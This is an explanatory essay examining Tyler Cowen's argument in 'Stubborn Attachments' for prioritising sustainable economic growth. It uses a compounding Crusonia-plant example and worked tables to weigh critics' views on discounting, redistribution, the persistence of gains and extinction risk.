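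Some economists measure a country's total wealth, which includes skills, health, technology and natural resources. *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth* treats growth as sustainable if a country maintains that wealth. An article from Project Syndicate (2014) reports that over three decades both output and wealth per person rose in China and in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, while both fell in sub-Saharan Africa. China and the OECD countries lost natural capital but accumulated more than enough other capital to make up for it. Someone who gives nature a high weight could reject the conclusion that these gains made up for the loss. McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley (2023), in *Is Economic Growth Sustainable?*, found important inconsistencies between the ways the World Bank and the United Nations Environment Programme measure sustainability.

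Cowen argues that the parts of Wealth Plus usually rise together. He told Gillespie that for many purposes it behaves like GDP, and that wealthier societies generally take better care of the environment. He told Wiblin that cleaner air in Beijing would make people both healthier and more productive. He also thinks good institutions promote both growth and stability. But he offers no solution for cases where growth and stability conflict, and he thinks nobody has a good theory for weighing human interests against those of other animals.

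This answer works when output, leisure and the environment all improve, because Wealth Plus then rises whatever weights people give them. Lemieux cites Arrow's theorem and doubts that people could ever agree on what Wealth Plus means, but the theorem is no obstacle when nearly everyone prefers the same outcome. But if a dam produces cheap electricity and floods a valley, some people will count it as growth and others as decline, and Cowen gives them no way to settle the disagreement. They still have to weigh gains against losses, which he had hoped growth would let them avoid.

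## Whether growth lasts, and how much it should count

Even people who agree on what should grow can disagree about whether a gain made today will still matter in a century. Suppose a storm destroys 20% of a 100-tonne Crusonia plant, and the owners go on eating half of each year's growth, as in plan B. The plant restarts from 80 tonnes and grows 5% a year. After 50 years it weighs 917 tonnes instead of the 1,147 it would have weighed without the storm, which is still 20% less, and the gap will stay at 20% in every later year.

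In an economy with diminishing returns, the gap closes because capital is scarcer after the storm, so each new unit yields more. For a while, the economy grows faster than it would have otherwise. The standard version of this is the Solow model, named after Robert Solow. If the gap shrinks by 2% a year, half of it is gone in about 35 years.

Cowen also considers increasing returns, under which a single loss lowers the growth rate itself. The table shows how far each economy lags behind where it would have been without the storm, assuming that under increasing returns the storm also cuts growth from 5% to 4.9%.

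| Years after the storm | Crusonia | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 20% | 12% | 22% |
| 50 | 20% | 7% | 24% |
| 100 | 20% | 3% | 27% |

*“Stubborn Attachments” by Tyler Cowen* (2018) quotes a passage from Cowen's book in which he says that everything depends on whether a gain or loss keeps compounding or shrinks until it no longer matters. He thinks people who believe in increasing returns should be much more sceptical of redistribution that doesn't help growth than people who believe in Solow's model should be.

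The economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it*, guesses that about 99% of growth policies raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. He thinks science and technology set a potential income for the whole world, and each country reaches some share of it. Reforms might take North Korea from 10% of that potential to 60%, roughly where he puts South Korea, and then the extra growth would stop. North Koreans would be six times as rich, which is enough for Cowen's easy comparison. But a reform that takes a country from 60% to 63% makes its people 5% richer, and the gain stays at 5%.

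### Places that were rich long ago

Cowen told Wiblin that countries that did well several hundred years ago still benefit today, and that one paper suggests a region's success in the year 500 helps predict its success now. He did not name the paper, but he may have meant *Was the Wealth of Nations determined in 1000 BC?* by Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), although it uses data for 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500 rather than 500. The data cover which technologies the predecessors of today's nations used at each date. The strongest link the three economists found was between technology in 1500 and income per person today. *The Persistance Of Technological Gaps* (2010) quotes Easterly's summary that technology in 1500 explains 78% of the present income difference between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Easterly called the data "crude but informative".

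Comin and colleagues suggest that people who already use many technologies can adopt new ones more cheaply, which would make early gains last. But the economist Dietrich Vollrath, whom DeLong (2016) quotes in *Must-Read*, thinks the technology of 1500 matters mainly as a sign of differences in culture or institutions. A field with better soil can produce more in both 1500 and today, even if it recovers from every storm within a few years. A lasting difference between two places is therefore weak evidence that a one-time gain would last.

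Other comparisons give different results. *Western Reversal since the Neolithic* covers about 60 countries and 1,400 small regions, and finds that places where farming began earlier are poorer today. In *What Predicts Growth?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes Enrico Spolaore's finding that the most populous regions in 1500 were no richer than others in 2005. Yet people whose ancestors came from the first regions with farming and large states tended to live in richer places, so the advantage may have moved with the people. But within countries in the Americas, the World Bank's *A landscape that Columbus would recognize* reports that today's prosperous regions closely match the centres of indigenous population before 1492.

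*Another, Simpler Look* re-examines the evidence of Comin and colleagues and concludes that early advantages last only for limited periods. Some places have lost their lead much faster. *Foundations of Long-run Prosperity* gives the example of Cleveland, one of the wealthiest cities in the United States around 1920.

All these studies compare places with one another. If every country lost half its income, the ranking would stay the same, so even a ranking that never changed would not show that the world's progress will last.

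### More gardeners for the same growth

Knight expected investment to keep producing knowledge, but each new discovery may take more work than the last. In the model that the economist Charles Jones uses, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows. If doubling the effort eventually raises income by about 40%, then income grows about 2% a year when effort grows 4% a year. If effort stays constant, however large, growth fades towards zero, although income can keep rising.

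Jones attributes part of American growth over the past half century to rising education and a rising share of people doing research, neither of which can continue forever. Cowen expects the world's population to level off and then decline a little, which would make it harder to keep adding researchers. Jones notes that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas. In 2018 Cowen named artificial intelligence as a possible source of the next burst of growth and expected a slowdown after it.

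Cowen's deeper worry is that progress will reverse. In his Cato Unbound essay, *The Case for the Longer Term*, he says the book's weakest point is that improvements may be temporary and incomes may drift back to their old level. He told Wiblin that he does not refute this view, but he argues that if progress has a 63% chance and decline 37%, progress still dominates the calculation. Giving up a tonne today for a 63% chance of ten tonnes later brings 6.3 tonnes on average.

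If the chance were 1%, the later harvest would have to exceed 100 tonnes. Cowen concedes that his argument might then resemble Pascal's Wager, which recommends believing in God for a small chance of an enormous reward. Hanson is blunter in his November 2018 review, writing that if governments aim all their policies at a tiny chance of endless growth, those policies will almost certainly look like a huge mistake later.

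### The plant nobody eats

If gains do last, giving every year equal weight can leave no best time to eat the plant. Suppose welfare rises in proportion to the tonnes eaten. The owners of a 100-tonne plant that grows 10% a year could eat all of it today, or they could wait and eat 110 tonnes after a year, 259 after ten years, or about 1.4 million after a century. Waiting one more year is always better, but if they always wait, they never eat, which is the worst plan. Discounting at 5% doesn't help, because the plant still grows faster than the discount rate.

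Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that extra consumption matters less to people who already have more. Suppose its value falls with the square of consumption, so that someone who eats twice as much values another mouthful a quarter as much. The owners should then keep postponing meals until an extra 1.1 tonnes next year is worth only as much to them as 1 tonne this year. That happens when next year's harvest is √1.1, or about 1.049, times this year's. For the harvest to rise 4.9% every year, the plant must also grow 4.9%. The owners therefore leave 4.9 of the first year's 10 tonnes of growth on the plant and eat 5.1, almost the same as in plan B.

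Under this rule, welfare in any year falls short of an upper limit by 1/*C*, where *C* is the harvest in tonnes. The best plan has the smallest total shortfall over all future years.

| Share of growth eaten | First harvest (tonnes) | Yearly rise in harvest | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 7.5% | 5.733 |
| 50% (plan B) | 5.0 | 5.0% | 4.200 |
| 51.2% (best) | 5.1 | 4.9% | 4.198 |
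| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5% | 5.467 |
| 100% (plan A) | 10.0 | 0% | no limit |

This escape works only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough. If that value halved when consumption doubled, the harvest would have to rise 10% a year, and the owners would again have nothing to eat. If it fell with the cube of consumption, they would eat 6.8 tonnes in the first year. Someone who cares only about the worst-off generation would choose plan A, because any saving makes the first generation poorer than the rest. Cowen attributes this reasoning to the philosopher John Rawls, who at times seemed to favour an economy that doesn't grow, and sees it as a reason to reject Rawls's whole argument.

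Cowen accepts that extra wealth may matter less to the rich. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), he wrote that people can "discount for wealth without using a separate discount rate for time". But this weakens the case for growth when growth makes future people much richer. Under the square rule, an extra dollar is worth a ninth as much to people who are three times as rich. Sumner complains that the book sometimes treats not discounting well-being as if it meant not discounting consumption. He wishes he had saved less when young, because an extra $100 then would have been worth more to him than an extra $2,000 now.

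### Callard's complaint

The owners in this example save about half their income, far more than most people do. Cowen doesn't ask for anything that drastic. He gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live, but he advises people to work hard, look after their families and protect existing institutions. Callard finds it odd that radical premises lead to such ordinary advice.

Callard thinks Cowen was looking for a way out of Peter Singer's argument. Singer says that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give up luxuries to save children far away. When Callard put the argument to her nine-year-old son, he insisted on giving all his savings, about $50, to Oxfam. In her reading, Cowen extends Singer's concern to future people, so buying a cinema ticket also does some good because it supports an economy that will make later generations richer.

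Cowen denies that his book defends things as they are, and points to its opening claim that "we have lost our way in a fundamental manner". He also told Wiblin that his theory's demands are close to common sense, and that this counts in its favour because people won't follow a morality that requires them to remake human nature.

He replied to Callard that the obligation to save is much weaker while returns are low. In Crusonia, under the square rule, this is wrong, because even if the plant grew only 2% a year, its owners should still eat only about half the growth. The reply works better if people also grow richer from discoveries that their own saving did not fund, because their descendants will then be well off anyway and need less help.

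### Help for people alive today

Kim uses compounding to argue for spending more now. He estimates that even with growth of less than 2% a year, American output per person will rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. Since his grandchildren will be much richer than he is, he would give up some growth for better-funded colleges and a minimum wage of $15 an hour.

The square rule gives one way to test this. Under it, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to a worker on $30,000 as to someone on $90,000, the average Kim expects in 2050. To do as much good for that average person, a dollar invested in 2019, when Kim was writing, would have to become nine dollars by 2050, which takes a return of 7.3% a year. At Crusonia's 10% it would become 19 dollars, and investing would be better. At 5% it would become about $4.50, and Kim would be right. The return needed also depends on who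 receives the proceeds. If they went to workers on $45,000 in 2050, the dollar would only have to become $2.25, which takes less than 3% a year.

Dourado objected that Kim was doing ethics backwards by asking how Cowen's argument fits the political views Kim already holds. Dourado said that anyone who accepts the premises and reasoning should accept the conclusion, even if it is uncomfortable. But Kim had also asked why people who will be rich anyway should become richer, and Dourado's reply does not answer that. Some of the reforms Dourado recommends, such as looser safety standards for new technologies and less spending on health care, would also burden people alive today.

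Cowen's proposal to spend less on the elderly relies partly on a comparison with houses. Nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild, and he thinks the possibility of replacement should also count for something when we value lives. Callard answers that a new child does not replace a dead relative. She suggests asking how much care a government owes each person. As a teacher, she owes each student comments on an outline but not on a full draft. Cowen replies that governments have to choose between lives in practice, so refusing to compare them evades the problem.

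Sumner separates redistributing income from redistributing consumption. In Crusonia, the first changes who owns the plant, and the second changes who eats the harvest. He thinks the rich need not feel guilty about investing money instead of giving it away, but perhaps should feel some guilt about spending $500 million on themselves. If a rich owner gives part of his dinner to a hungry neighbour, the gift doesn't shrink the plant. A tax that forces him to give might still make him save less, so the distinction weakens Cowen's objection to redistribution but doesn't remove it.

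Hanson agrees with Cowen's main claims but thinks Cowen avoids their unwelcome implications. He lists policies that might make people take a longer view, including untaxed inheritances, twenty-year terms for members of Congress and even contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. He asks which of them Cowen's admirers would accept. Cowen replied on Twitter that he already supported much of the list, though not presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies.

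One item on Hanson's list is a hypothetical kind of organization that reinvests nearly all its returns for centuries, much like a Crusonia plant that its owners hardly ever cut. If such a fund earned 5% a year while the world's wealth grew 3%, its share of that wealth would double about every 36 years. A fund with a thousandth of the world's assets would own half of them after about 320 years, if both rates held. Hanson expects returns to fall as such funds grow, which would make distant benefits count for more in investors' decisions. But people would live in homes and work for firms owned by organizations that are accountable to nobody.

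### Growth and survival

Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, shares Cowen's concern for the distant future. He asked why that concern should lead people to work on faster growth rather than on preventing human extinction.

How much growth should count depends on whether it has a ceiling. Suppose income can rise to at most 50 times its present level. It reaches that ceiling after 198 years at 2% growth and after 158 years at 2.5%. In total, the faster economy produces extra income equal to about 1,470 years of today's income, all of it before year 198. Preventing extinction saves every year that follows, so its value rises with the length of the future. The last column of the table shows how large a cut in the risk of immediate extinction would be worth as much as the faster growth.

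| Civilization lasts | Total at 2% growth, in years of today's income | Extra from 2.5% growth | Equivalent cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 17,600 | 1,470 | 8.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 492,600 | 1,470 | 0.3 points |
| 50,000 years | 2,492,600 | 1,470 | 0.06 points |

These figures count every dollar equally. If extra income matters less to the rich, faster growth is worth even less compared with survival.

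Cowen expects civilization to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, and he thinks the world will end before growth reaches any ceiling. That is a reasonable defence of putting growth first over a few centuries. He also told Wiblin that growth would still dominate if everything ended in 10,000 years, which is harder to believe. At 2% a year for that long, income would multiply by an 87-digit number, larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

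Cowen's horizon is short mainly because he expects a catastrophic war eventually. He puts the chance of a collapse into a much poorer and more violent world at 10% or more over the next thousand years. If the risk stayed at 10% per thousand years, civilization would have about a 0.5% chance of avoiding such a collapse for 50,000 years. Halving the risk would raise that chance to about 8% and double the average wait for a collapse, from about 9,500 years to 19,500. A short horizon is therefore also a reason to try to reduce the risk of collapse. Wiblin suggested that if countries are likely to destroy civilization because they cannot coordinate, improving coordination should be Cowen's top priority.

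Cowen replied that growth and safety usually go together. Poor societies are easier to conquer and less able to survive droughts, and a stagnant United States could not protect its allies or pay for defences against asteroids. Wiblin granted that stagnation would be dangerous, but doubted that going from 4% growth to 8% would make anyone safer. He worried that technology was improving faster than the institutions that control it. Cowen thought institutions were improving faster, because most of the world's recent growth had come from better management and institutions rather than new inventions.

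Cowen considers nuclear weapons the most important issue and encourages people to work on it. But he doesn't know what most individuals could usefully do about it, whereas he thinks nearly everyone can contribute something to growth. Wiblin replies that people already earn money by making the economy grow, so someone who wants to do good may achieve more by working on risks that few others are trying to reduce.

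Dourado asked Cowen about a gamble with equal chances of tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilization. On average, it would raise wealth by 50%. Cowen said he would refuse a 51% chance of doubling everything against a 49% chance of losing it, because he gives extinction special weight.
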